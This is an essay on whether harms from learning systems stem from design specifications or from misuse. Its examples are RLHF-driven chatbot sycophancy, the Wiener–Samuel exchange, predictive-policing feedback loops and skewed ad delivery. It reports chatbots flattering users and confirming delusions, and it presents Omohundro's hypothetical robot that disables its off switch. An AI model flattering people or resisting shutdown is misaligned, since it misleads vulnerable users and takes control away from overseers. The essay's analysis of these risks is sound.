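# Are the harms of learning systems a matter of design specification or of misuse?

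## What does it mean to treat a harm as a design matter or as misuse?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data or feedback instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, recommendation feeds and chatbots are examples. Such a system can do harm even when neither its developers nor its users intend any, and people disagree about what kind of failure this is. Some blame the requirements the maker built the system to meet, and expect the maker to prevent the harm. This is the design framing. Others, who take the misuse framing, attribute the harm to how somebody used the system and want to prevent it through rules and limits on use.

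Suppose a company builds a chatbot from a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Users can rate each reply thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company tunes the model to give more of the kinds of reply that users rate well. Users somewhat prefer replies that agree with them, so over several rounds of tuning the chatbot increasingly agrees with whatever they type. For most users the harm is small, such as an evening spent on a poor business plan that the chatbot called brilliant. But one user has come to believe that his neighbours signal to him through the street lights, and the chatbot agrees and praises him for noticing.

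Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy, and the example of the man with the street lights is plausible. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations submitted by users, and found that the chatbot had professed affection and misrepresented its own sentience or abilities to every one of them. These users were not a random sample, so the study cannot show how common this is. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts to roughly 560,000 people. It is unknown how many of them the chatbot made worse.

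### The parts of a learning system

Saying that "the algorithm" did this conflates several things. The learning mechanism is the rule by which a system changes its behaviour in response to data or feedback. In the chatbot, this rule makes high-scoring replies more likely. The objective is the quantity that the rule raises or lowers, here the rating that a reply would probably get. The feedback consists of many thumb ratings from particular people on particular replies. The learned behaviour that results is agreement, which nobody at the company wrote down. Finally, the company deploys the chatbot to some public, with features such as a memory of earlier chats and with whatever warnings it chooses.

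Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the mechanism, the objective and the feedback fit together in this kind of tuning, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements. This is a second program that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a reply $y$ to a message $x$. They then tune the chatbot to raise the score without straying too far from where it started. In the idealised case the tuned chatbot gives each reply with probability

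$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the chatbot before tuning and $\beta$ measures how hard the tuning pushes. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the untuned chatbot endorses the street-light theory in 30% of its replies and contradicts it in the rest, and the reward model scores endorsement one point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the share of endorsements rises to 54%, and with $\beta = 2$ to 76%. If the reward model scores contradiction one point higher instead, the same formula with $\beta = 1$ takes endorsement down to 14%. Tuning amplifies a tilt in the reward, as Shapira and colleagues put it, but does not create one.

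The tilt comes partly from the raters, but less simply than the example suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. In the most tilted one, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%; the rest were ties. In many of these cases the user was right, and agreement was the correct response. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like. It was slightly negative (−2.3) in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries to study diverse values. Thumbs ratings from a product's own users look more like Chatbot Arena's votes, and the company chose to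 collect feedback that way, even if it did not choose how users would rate the replies.

Some sycophancy appears before ratings play any part in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test thirteen versions of open models at successive stages of training. Before any tuning by its developers, every model already leaned towards an answer that somebody had asserted in the question. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every tuned version. These were fairly small models, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from conversation, but the result counts against attributing all sycophancy to ratings.

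### What a specification is

In engineering, a specification is a description of how a system should behave. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A statement specification sets out what the system should accomplish, and a solution specification sets out how to check whether an output does so. For the chatbot, the statement might be to give useful and accurate answers and not to confirm a user's delusion. The company needs some way to check millions of replies against that statement, and it uses a reward model, which predicts ratings. *Specifications* classes a reward model as a weak form of solution specification. The weakness matters here because a man who has a delusion about the street lights will give a thumbs up to a reply that confirms it.

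Some authors use "specification" more widely. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of the specification. That is a reasonable way to think about a developer's job, but it makes almost any harm with a technical cause a specification failure, so the definition partly settles the dispute between the two framings. In the narrower sense, a specification is the set of stated requirements that a system must meet, including what it must not do and under which conditions. This definition leaves the question open.

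A product can still fail to meet a stated requirement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes the objective that designers have in mind (their wishes), the one they use to build the system (the blueprint), and the one that best describes what the system does (the behaviour). The wishes and the blueprint can differ. In an example from *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), a designer encodes safe driving as always giving way, and the car never turns at a busy junction. Using ratings as a stand-in for good advice is the same kind of mistake, which is why *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis that grew out of a conference of more than 100 people, classifies the pandering chatbot as a specification problem.

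A system can also behave differently from its design specification. If raters reward agreement only when the user is right, but users are usually right, the model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. The man with the street lights would then get the same reply, even though the requirement was sound and the raters followed it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the company's own specification prohibited this.

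### Intended purpose and actual use

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider says it is for. Misuse is any use that does not fit that purpose, whether or not it is malicious. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable when the provider could expect it from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (European law has its own wording for these terms). The chatbot can do harm however far its actual use departs from its intended purpose.

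In the plainest case, malicious misuse, a relative who wants the man's money uses the chatbot to write messages that feed his fears. Misuse can also be foreseeable but without malice. Suppose the company offers the chatbot for office writing, and the man uses it at night to decide whether he still needs his medication. He means no harm, and anybody who has watched people use chatbots could have predicted this use. Ordinary use can also go wrong. Suppose the company offers a general assistant for questions of any kind, and the man uses it as offered. He asks a question, and the chatbot agrees with him.

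In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even that user can become confident of something outlandish after a long exchange with a sycophantic chatbot. The effect persisted when they barred the simulated chatbot from stating falsehoods, and also when they told the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This is a simulation and no patient took part, but it shows that ordinary use can go wrong without faulty reasoning.

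Developers do not always distinguish malice from accident. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, put both under "misuse case", partly because one safeguard often works for both. Software that checks its inputs, for example, stops both an attacker and a careless typist. They want developers to look for misuse cases at every major stage, from planning to decommissioning. Grouping malice and accident together is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the difference in intent matters much more for assigning responsibility.

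Awkwardly, the provider writes the intended purpose. If the company adds a line to its terms that excludes mental-health topics, the man's question changes from ordinary use to misuse, though neither he nor the chatbot has changed. People do bring such questions to chatbots. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which users wanted personal guidance. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, it reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

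### Learning that stops and learning that continues

An adaptive system is one that learns its behaviour, whether the learning stops before release or continues in use. If the company stops tuning the chatbot before release, testers can examine the same model that people will use, but if tuning continues after release, the version that passed the tests is soon out of date. The chatbot's replies also influence what people type and how they rate them, and those ratings go into the next round of tuning. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it learns from next.

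Many products fall between these cases. The company may freeze the model but let the chatbot keep notes about each user and place them before every new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues simulated this with 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, even though the models themselves had not changed. Long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so the length of the added text does not explain the rise. A tester who starts every conversation without stored notes would miss the effect.

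### The two framings, applied to the chatbot

The case for the design framing starts from who can do something about the tilt. It is present in every copy of the chatbot, users cannot see the reward that produced it, and the provider can change it for everyone at once. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, make the general point about incidents with artificial intelligence: the people affected bear the harm, while the organisations that provide or deploy the system are the ones who can prevent it. (A deployer is an organisation that puts somebody else's system to work, for instance a wellness firm that runs the chatbot inside its own app.)

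The misuse framing is stronger than its name suggests, and it need not blame a sick man for being sick. A general assistant serves an enormous range of people, and OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. The warm, affirming reply that harms one person may be just what a grieving person needs. If the provider makes the chatbot more argumentative, every user has to put up with the change. Use controls limit who may use a system or for what, through measures such as terms of use, access checks and account bans. In principle, they can be aimed at the few conversations that are dangerous.

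| | Design framing | Misuse framing |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The objective rewarded approval, and no effective requirement kept the chatbot from confirming a false belief | A person relied on a general assistant to judge his own beliefs while he was ill, a use it was not fit for |
| Who should act | The provider, before release | Whoever controls access (provider or deployer), together with the user and the people around him |
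| What should be tested | Replies to users with false beliefs, over long conversations and with memory switched on | Whether warnings, access checks and the detection of risky use work in practice |
| What should be changed | The ratings collected, the reward, the stated requirements | Terms of use, access, and the response to accounts that show signs of danger |

OpenAI addresses design and misuse in separate documents. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its usage policies describe how people should use its products. When training teaches a model something contrary to the Model Spec, OpenAI treats that as "a serious bug", and so as a matter of design.

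A single harm can result from both design and misuse. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces the agreeableness of chatbots to how developers design and train them, and also describes a user who trusts the replies more and more until his beliefs lose touch with what others around him know. Removing either the agreeableness or the growing reliance might well change the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or the interaction among them before they blame the objective. That is good advice for finding causes, but even a complete list of them doesn't settle which one somebody should have removed. The dispute between the framings is therefore partly about where prevention would work, how much it would burden other users, and who should be responsible for it.

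Even the border between the two kinds of prevention can depend on what counts as the product. Suppose the company leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that recognises talk of persecution and shows the user a helpline number. The company has changed its design if the product includes the filter, but has added an outside control if the product is only the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses a similar case, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, and attributes the overlap between design and later control to different choices about what to count as part of the system.

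## Is a learning mechanism neutral, and would that excuse its designer?

A company whose chatbot deepened a man's delusion by flattering him can answer that it never designed the chatbot to flatter. It can say that it supplied a rule for learning from ratings, and that the same rule would have produced a chatbot that contradicted users if they had rated contradiction higher. People have argued over versions of this defence for about as long as programs have been able to learn.

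### The exchange of 1960

In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), he wrote that he had given it the rules of the game, "a sense of direction", and a list of features of play that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature should count, or whether it counted for or against a player. A program of this kind could beat its author after eight or ten hours of machine play.

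Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the program as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. A learning program periodically stops playing, reviews the record of earlier games to find which weighting of the features fits the wins better than the losses, and resumes play with new weights that nobody chose. Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand anything they build, but he worried that they may do so only long after the machine has finished.

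An off switch is of little use to an operator who finds out too late that he needs it. Wiener gave the example of a machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win by those rules while the country perishes. In a more ordinary example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also discussed the old fable in which a sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to fetching water and is close to drowning when his master comes back. He remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell in the library,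 he might have drowned first.

Not all of these failures are clearly the designer's fault. In the war game, the makers wrote a bad objective. The factory also has a bad objective, but news reaches its owner slowly, and it could fail this way without learning anything. The apprentice is an unauthorised user who borrowed a spell that worked well enough for the sorcerer. In Goethe's version, which Wiener retells in *God and Golem, Inc*, the sorcerer comes home and scolds the boy. One could as easily blame the sorcerer, because his spell set no upper limit on the water and he used it where a lazy boy could overhear it.

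Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer laid down. He held to this view. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his prediction that machines would modify their own rules and design other machines, but only after people had shown them how. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

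I̶t is hard to find a fact about the checkers program on which the two men disagreed.

Samuel and Wiener both knew that nobody had typed in the winning weights. Samuel thought it was enough that the weights followed from things he had typed in. But Wiener thought programmers had lost foresight, and someone can write down the axioms of geometry without foreseeing the theorems that follow from them.

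Samuel meant to reassure people, but his premise supports the design framing. If everything that comes out of a machine was put in by somebody, then somebody put in the chatbot's flattery, and the obvious candidate is the company that chose the ratings and the objective. Samuel also endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Most people would call it a design fault when an engineer builds a shortcoming into a product.

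The premise supports the misuse framing equally well, because "put in" does not specify by whom. Samuel wrote the program and picked the features himself, but the chatbot's users supply its ratings, and the man with the street lights types in his own theory before the chatbot agrees with it. A company could therefore quote Samuel and mean that the users put it in.

Burck reports that Samuel allowed for an apparent exception, accepting that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, and that researchers had already built devices whose connections grew stronger automatically after a successful response. But Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Today's chatbots run on networks with automatically adjusted connections, but building them did not require copying a brain. Their developers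 still specify how the networks learn but no longer supply a list of features that might matter, so they "put in" considerably less than Samuel did.

### Neutral in intention, in form and in effect

Some of the confusion comes from the word "neutral". A learning mechanism is neutral in intention if nobody chose it to cause the harm, neutral in form if it applies the same rule whatever the data, and neutral in effect if it does not tend to favor some outcomes over others. People confuse these senses, usually by starting from neutrality in intention or form, which is easy to show, and concluding that the mechanism is neutral in effect, the sense that would help a defendant.

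Take gradient descent, the rule behind most modern learning systems:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w).$$

Here $w$ is the system's adjustable numbers, $L$ is an objective to reduce, and $\eta$ is the step size. At each step, the computer finds the small change to $w$ that would lower $L$ fastest, and makes it. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the method in 1847 for solving equations, so it is neutral in intention towards chatbots. It is also neutral in form, because the formula never changes.

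The learning rule is nearly neutral in effect. Without an $L$ it has no direction, and reversing the sign of an $L$ that trains a model to flatter users would train it to contradict them. But the rule itself slightly favors some solutions over others. Suppose a reward model scores each reply by adding one weight if the reply is true and another if it agrees with the user. In the training data the users are always right, so every reply is either true and agreeable, with a score of 1, or neither, with a score of 0. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit these data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero raises both weights equally, because nothing in the data separates them, and stops at 0.5 each. If a user is then wrong, like the man with the street lights, a false reply that agrees with him scores 0.5, and so does a true reply that contradicts him. A different rule could have put all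 the weight on truth and fitted the data just as well. The rule itself determines only what the objective and the data leave open, but they leave a lot open in a network with billions of parameters.

Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs so as to do better by some criterion of merit. On that definition, a rule without a criterion can be neutral, but it isn't yet learning anything. Once somebody supplies the criterion, it becomes doubtful that the rule's effects are neutral.

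Imagine that the chatbot has a single dial, from 0 to 10, for how firmly it contradicts people. Nine users in ten do best at 2. The tenth is unwell and does best at 10. Assume, generously, that the company can measure what each user needs. If the objective is to minimise the average squared distance between the dial and the need, gradient descent settles at the mean,

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8,$$

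which is 0.8 away from what most users need and 7.2 away from what the unwell need. If the company minimises the plain distance instead, the dial settles at 2, and the unwell are 8 away. If it goes back to squared distance but counts the two groups equally, the dial moves to 6 and everybody is 4 away.

The rule was the same in all of these versions, and nobody meant harm. When the company picked the objective, it also decided who would bear the error, quite possibly without realising it. Deployment matters too. A dial at 2.8 does no harm worth mentioning in an office where nobody is unwell. If the unwell users stop using the chatbot and their data leave with them, the dial moves towards 2, although nobody has changed the rule. The bias that Shapira and colleagues found in preference tuning arises in the same way, because a rule that favours no particular outcome amplifies whatever bias the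 reward contains.

### What neutrality would excuse

A designer with neutral intentions is not guilty of malice but may still have been careless, and people are regularly held responsible for carelessness. Neutrality of form is an even weaker excuse, since a flat fee also applies one rule to everyone yet burdens the poor more than the rich. Neutrality of effect would be a real excuse. It works for Cauchy, who devised gradient descent, and probably for a programmer who publishes a general-purpose version for anyone to use. The company that used gradient descent to train a system on users' ratings, then released it to the public, cannot use this excuse.

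The company could argue better that it could not have foreseen the harm. Wiener's work gives this some support, since he thought that automatic programming takes away the designer's effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. But a designer who knows this also knows to expect surprises, which weakens the argument. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener wanted designers to foresee every step of the process they automate, which nobody could do for a general assistant with millions of users.

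He gave a more usable standard in the same book. He argued that people mostly get what they want by checking intermediate results and turning back in time, so the danger grows when nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. He would not have wanted to ride in the first automatically steered car without a way to take over the steering. He thought fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were not enough because they guard against dangers somebody has already recognised. A designer who could not have predicted a particular harm may still be at fault for leaving no way to notice it and stop the machine.

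Wiener also suspected that some people like machines because they can shift responsibility for a disastrous decision onto a device that seems objective and that they cannot fully understand. Taddeo and Floridi (2018), in *How AI can be a force for good*, favour a model that distributes moral responsibility among designers, regulators and users regardless of what they intended. This leaves open how much responsibility each should bear.

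### Whether artefacts carry values

Philosophers of technology also disagree about whether artefacts in general are neutral. The value-neutrality thesis holds that tools are neither good nor bad and that moral judgement applies only to what people do with them. *On Guns and other Devices* presents the American gun lobby's slogan, that people, not guns, do the killing, as the popular form of the thesis. The opposing view is that technologies shape a way of life, so a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly.

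Most academic philosophers reject the neutrality thesis. Its fullest defence is *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (Pitt 2014). Joseph Pitt argues that values belong to people, who act on them. He accepts that designers' values affect the product through their decisions, but says that an inspector who takes the product apart will find steel and concrete and no values. He adds that so many people work on a large project that it would be hard to say whose values the product contained. He challenges opponents to show that "this artefact has values" is more than a figure of speech about the people around it.

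The usual reply, as Heyndels describes it, is that some products are value-laden because their designers had moral values or immoral aims in mind. The best-known example comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which claims that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses, and the poor and Black passengers who depended on them, could not reach the beaches. The history is shaky. Pitt cites a 1999 article by Woolgar and Cooper whose title ranks the bridges among "urban legends". Even if the story is true, the reply does not apply to learning systems, because nobody at the chatbot company had a purpose like the one Winner ascribed to Moses.

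Winner's second example fits much better. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which was expensive and paid off only on large farms. Small growers went out of business and farm workers lost their jobs. Winner thought the machine fitted an existing pattern of research and profit that kept favouring the same people, and he did not think anyone had plotted the result. Pitt could answer that growers and universities made those decisions, not the harvester. That seems right, but the harvester still tended to favour large farms.

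In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess a debate between Pitt and David Morrow, who uses economics to reach a similar conclusion. Morrow takes the neutrality thesis to mean that a technology can do harm on balance only if its users want something bad. He then argues that a technology can change the incentives for ordinary choices so that decent people end up collectively worse off, for instance by making it more rewarding not to cooperate. It can also reinforce their tendency to give the near future too much weight. This describes the chatbot's users fairly well, since each of them enjoys a little agreement and rates it accordingly, but none of them chooses the overall result.

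Ibo van de Poel (2020), in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, tries to meet Pitt's demand for something definite. On his account, a system embodies a value only if its designers intended it to serve that value and the design tends to do so in proper use. He counts the people and institutions around an AI system as parts of it, and he warns that a system that adapts may lose the values its designers gave it, so it needs continued monitoring. His definition is clear, but it has an odd consequence for unintended harm. Nobody intended the chatbot to flatter, so flattery is not a value it embodies, however reliably it flatters. Van de Poel and Pitt could therefore agree about the chatbot, which is the case at issue here.

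They can agree because whether a mechanism is neutral is a separate question from whether its designer is excused. According to an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the neutrality thesis seems to absolve inventors of the ill effects of their creations. It would do so only if users were the only people whose choices count. Pitt locates all values in people, including designers, so a critic of the company can accept his whole thesis and still ask why it collected ratings from users who liked agreement. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, reject Pitt's thesis and conclude that designers must consider moral values when they build things. Their conclusion looks sound, since it requires only that designs have foreseeable tendencies.

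### Harmful behaviour from a harmless goal

In Wiener's examples, somebody gave the machine the wrong goal. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a capable enough system could do harm even when there is nothing wrong with its goal, which might be to play good chess. His argument applies to systems that choose between plans by comparing how well each would serve the goal. Suppose a chess robot calculates that it will win 100 more games if it keeps running, but that there is a 10% chance its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. Leaving the switch alone would yield 90 wins on average, while disabling it would yield 99 if that took as long as winning one game. The robot therefore disables the switch, and it doesn't need to fear death or dislike its owner to do so.

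The same reasoning applies to other steps that help with almost any goal. More computers, more money and a better version of its own program would all improve the robot's chess. A change to its goal would lead to less chess, so the robot has a reason to prevent that change. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. If he is right, a specification that only states a harmless goal is incomplete.

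The main objection is that Omohundro assumes the kind of system he warns about. He relied on economic theory, in which a rational agent acts as if it were maximising a utility function, a score for outcomes. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that awards a point for behaving in exactly that way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that consistency alone does not make a system seek resources or resist being switched off. For that, the system must also score states of the wider world, look far ahead and be able to act beyond its task.

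Samuel's checkers program had a goal and pursued it better than its author could, but it chose only among legal moves, so it never considered plans involving its off switch. A chess robot that values only the current game and can only move pieces is equally safe to unplug. The objection therefore narrows Omohundro's argument without refuting it. It shifts attention from how the goal is worded to what the system can do and how long it pursues the goal. Developers usually set those limits, but a customer who connects a general-purpose model to the company's email and bank account also decides some of what it can do.

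## How can a learning system do harm when nobody misuses it?

Police forces use learning systems to plan patrols, advertisers to find customers, shops to set prices, and chatbot companies to please their users. Researchers have found ways each kind of system can do harm even when everyone uses it as intended, although some of the evidence comes only from simulations. The harms arise in different ways, so no single fix works for all of them.

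### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. The software's objective is to accurately predict future recorded incidents from past ones. Residents report some of these incidents, and officers on patrol discover others. The incidents that officers discover are a problem because officers can discover crime only where they patrol, and they patrol where the software predicts crime.

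*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for every crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If he finds a crime, he adds a ball of the same colour. He finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ on a day in A and $\lambda_B$ on a day in B. These are the true crime rates, so in the model he is equally observant in both districts and has no prejudice against either.

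Let $N$ be the number of balls and $p$ the share that are red. With probability $p\lambda_A$ the officer goes to A and finds a crime, which raises $p$ by $(1-p)/(N+1)$. With probability $(1-p)\lambda_B$ he goes to B and finds one, which lowers $p$ by $p/(N+1)$. The expected change in a day is therefore

$$E[\Delta p] = \frac{p\lambda_A(1-p) - (1-p)\lambda_B\,p}{N+1} = \frac{p(1-p)(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)}{N+1}.$$

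With 60 red balls and 40 black ones at the start, $p = 0.6$. If both crime rates are 10%, then on a given day $p$ rises by 0.0040 with probability 6% and falls by 0.0059 with probability 4%, so its expected change is zero. The districts are equally dangerous, yet nothing pulls the patrols back towards an even split. If the 60–40 balance in the old records came from luck, or from an earlier chief who disliked district A, the software tends to preserve it. Ensign and colleagues apply a known theorem that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40, the share usually ends up between about 50% and 70%.

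If A stays at 10% and B rises to 11%, the expected change at $p = 0.6$ is $0.24 \times (-0.01)/101$, or about −0.00002 a day. This is tiny, but the change is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all patrols eventually go to B. They think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give A 48% of them.

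This can take a long time, because each new record counts for less as $N$ grows. With one patrol a day, the expected path takes roughly 180 years to bring A's share from 60% down to 50%. The shift is faster if the gap between the districts is wider, or if the software discards old records so that $N$ stops growing. Ensign and colleagues used figures from Oakland, California, to simulate an urn that loses 1% of its balls each day. The two districts with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 records and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. A proportional split would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier district, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

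The force can correct this by discounting each find according to how often officers visit the district. If they spend 60% of their days in A, the force keeps the record of a crime found in A with probability 40% and of one found in B with probability 60%. If $p$ is the share of days spent in A, the expected additions per day are $p\lambda_A(1-p)$ for A and $(1-p)\lambda_B\,p$ for B, and their ratio is $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ whatever the value of $p$. With equal rates of 10%, each district adds 0.024 records a day and A's share of the records moves towards a half. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the additions are 0.024 and 0.0264, and A's share moves towards 47.6%. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

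This repair changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could apply it without the vendor's help. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial product, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the repair, the forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next. With it, they fluctuated noticeably around the right ratio.

Reports from residents also limit the damage, since people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally and the reports are accurate, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But reports are probably not that accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on Bogotá in which districts whose victims reported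 less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

Their own simulation, which covers 300 days in Baltimore, compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older practice in which analysts use simple statistics to find areas with a lot of past crime. Both produced feedback bias. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in a longer run. In some cases the bias sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas the best-known Oakland simulation had sent them to minority and low-income ones. Testers therefore can't tell from one city which neighbourhoods will suffer in another. A police chief who marks crimes with pins on a map and sends patrols to the pins could produce the same feedback loop without machine learning.

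Field evidence is limited. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol hotspots and days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time, which is what the urn model predicts.

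PredPol exists to help police forces decide where to send patrols. Ensign and colleagues stress that it predicts where somebody will report or discover an incident, which isn't the same as where crime will happen. A force that follows the forecasts and feeds the results back in is still using the software as intended, though a vendor might say that the police misuse the forecasts when they treat recorded crime as if it were all crime.

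### Advertisements that find the cheapest audience

Missing data cause the problem with patrols, but an online advertising system can keep a job advertisement from reaching women even when its data are good.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker analysed a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser explicitly meant it to be gender-neutral, yet fewer women than men saw it. This happened because advertisers prize young women as an audience, which makes showing them any ad more expensive, so a system that aims for the most views per dollar shows the ad to fewer of them. The same pattern appeared on other major platforms.

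Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and that each view of an employer's job ad costs 1 cent for a man and 2 cents for a woman. A system designed to buy as many views as possible will spend the first \$10 entirely on men. With \$20 it reaches 1,000 men and 500 women, and the employer has to spend \$30 to reach everybody. The system's objective doesn't refer to sex, and more accurate information about prices would not help the women.

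Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this on Facebook by spending more than \$8,500 on their own advertisements. They targeted the same advertisement at the same audience with daily budgets from \$1 to \$50. The share of men among the people who saw it fell from more than 55% at very low budgets to less than 45% at high budgets.

The price of reaching different users only partly explains who sees an advertisement. When an advertiser pays for clicks, Facebook also estimates how relevant the advertisement is to each user, based on who responded to past advertisements. Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, at the same time and with identical budgets and target audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black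 for jobs at taxi companies. All of these advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, so different prices for different users cannot explain the gaps between their audiences.

To test whether Facebook's system was only following differences in what users clicked on, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image data. When they targeted all adults in the United States, the invisible masculine pictures still went to more men than the invisible feminine ones did. Viewers could not have told the pictures apart, so the difference almost certainly came from the platform's automatic estimate of who would be interested.

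An advertiser can also exclude people on purpose. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". A family that never hears about a flat is equally affected whether a landlord chose to exclude them or an auction favoured viewers who were cheaper to reach, but banning the exclusion option prevents only the landlord's choice. After the investigation Facebook banned some targeting options for housing advertisements, and in a lawsuit settlement it agreed to remove age, gender and some location targeting for housing, jobs and credit.

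These are use controls, and Ali and colleagues argue that they could make the other problem worse. An advertiser who can't choose a narrow audience has to submit a broad one, which gives the delivery system more room to decide who sees the ad. Facebook had argued in litigation that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The experiments make that hard to accept, at least when it comes to who sees the ads.

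The researchers suggested several remedies but tested none of them. A platform could show job and housing advertisements to a random sample of the chosen audience, or move them to a separate listing that users browse themselves. It could also constrain the objective so that delivery meets some fairness standard. The budget experiment shows that prices alone can skew delivery, so turning off the relevance estimates would not be enough.

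Not every skew is wrongful. A cosmetics advertisement shown mostly to women may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break any law, while the same skew in job advertisements may be illegal discrimination. A platform cannot learn this difference from its click data, so someone has to state it as a requirement. The experiments date from 2019 and used the researchers' own advertisements, so they do not establish how a typical employer's advertisement fares today.

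### Prices that stay high without an agreement

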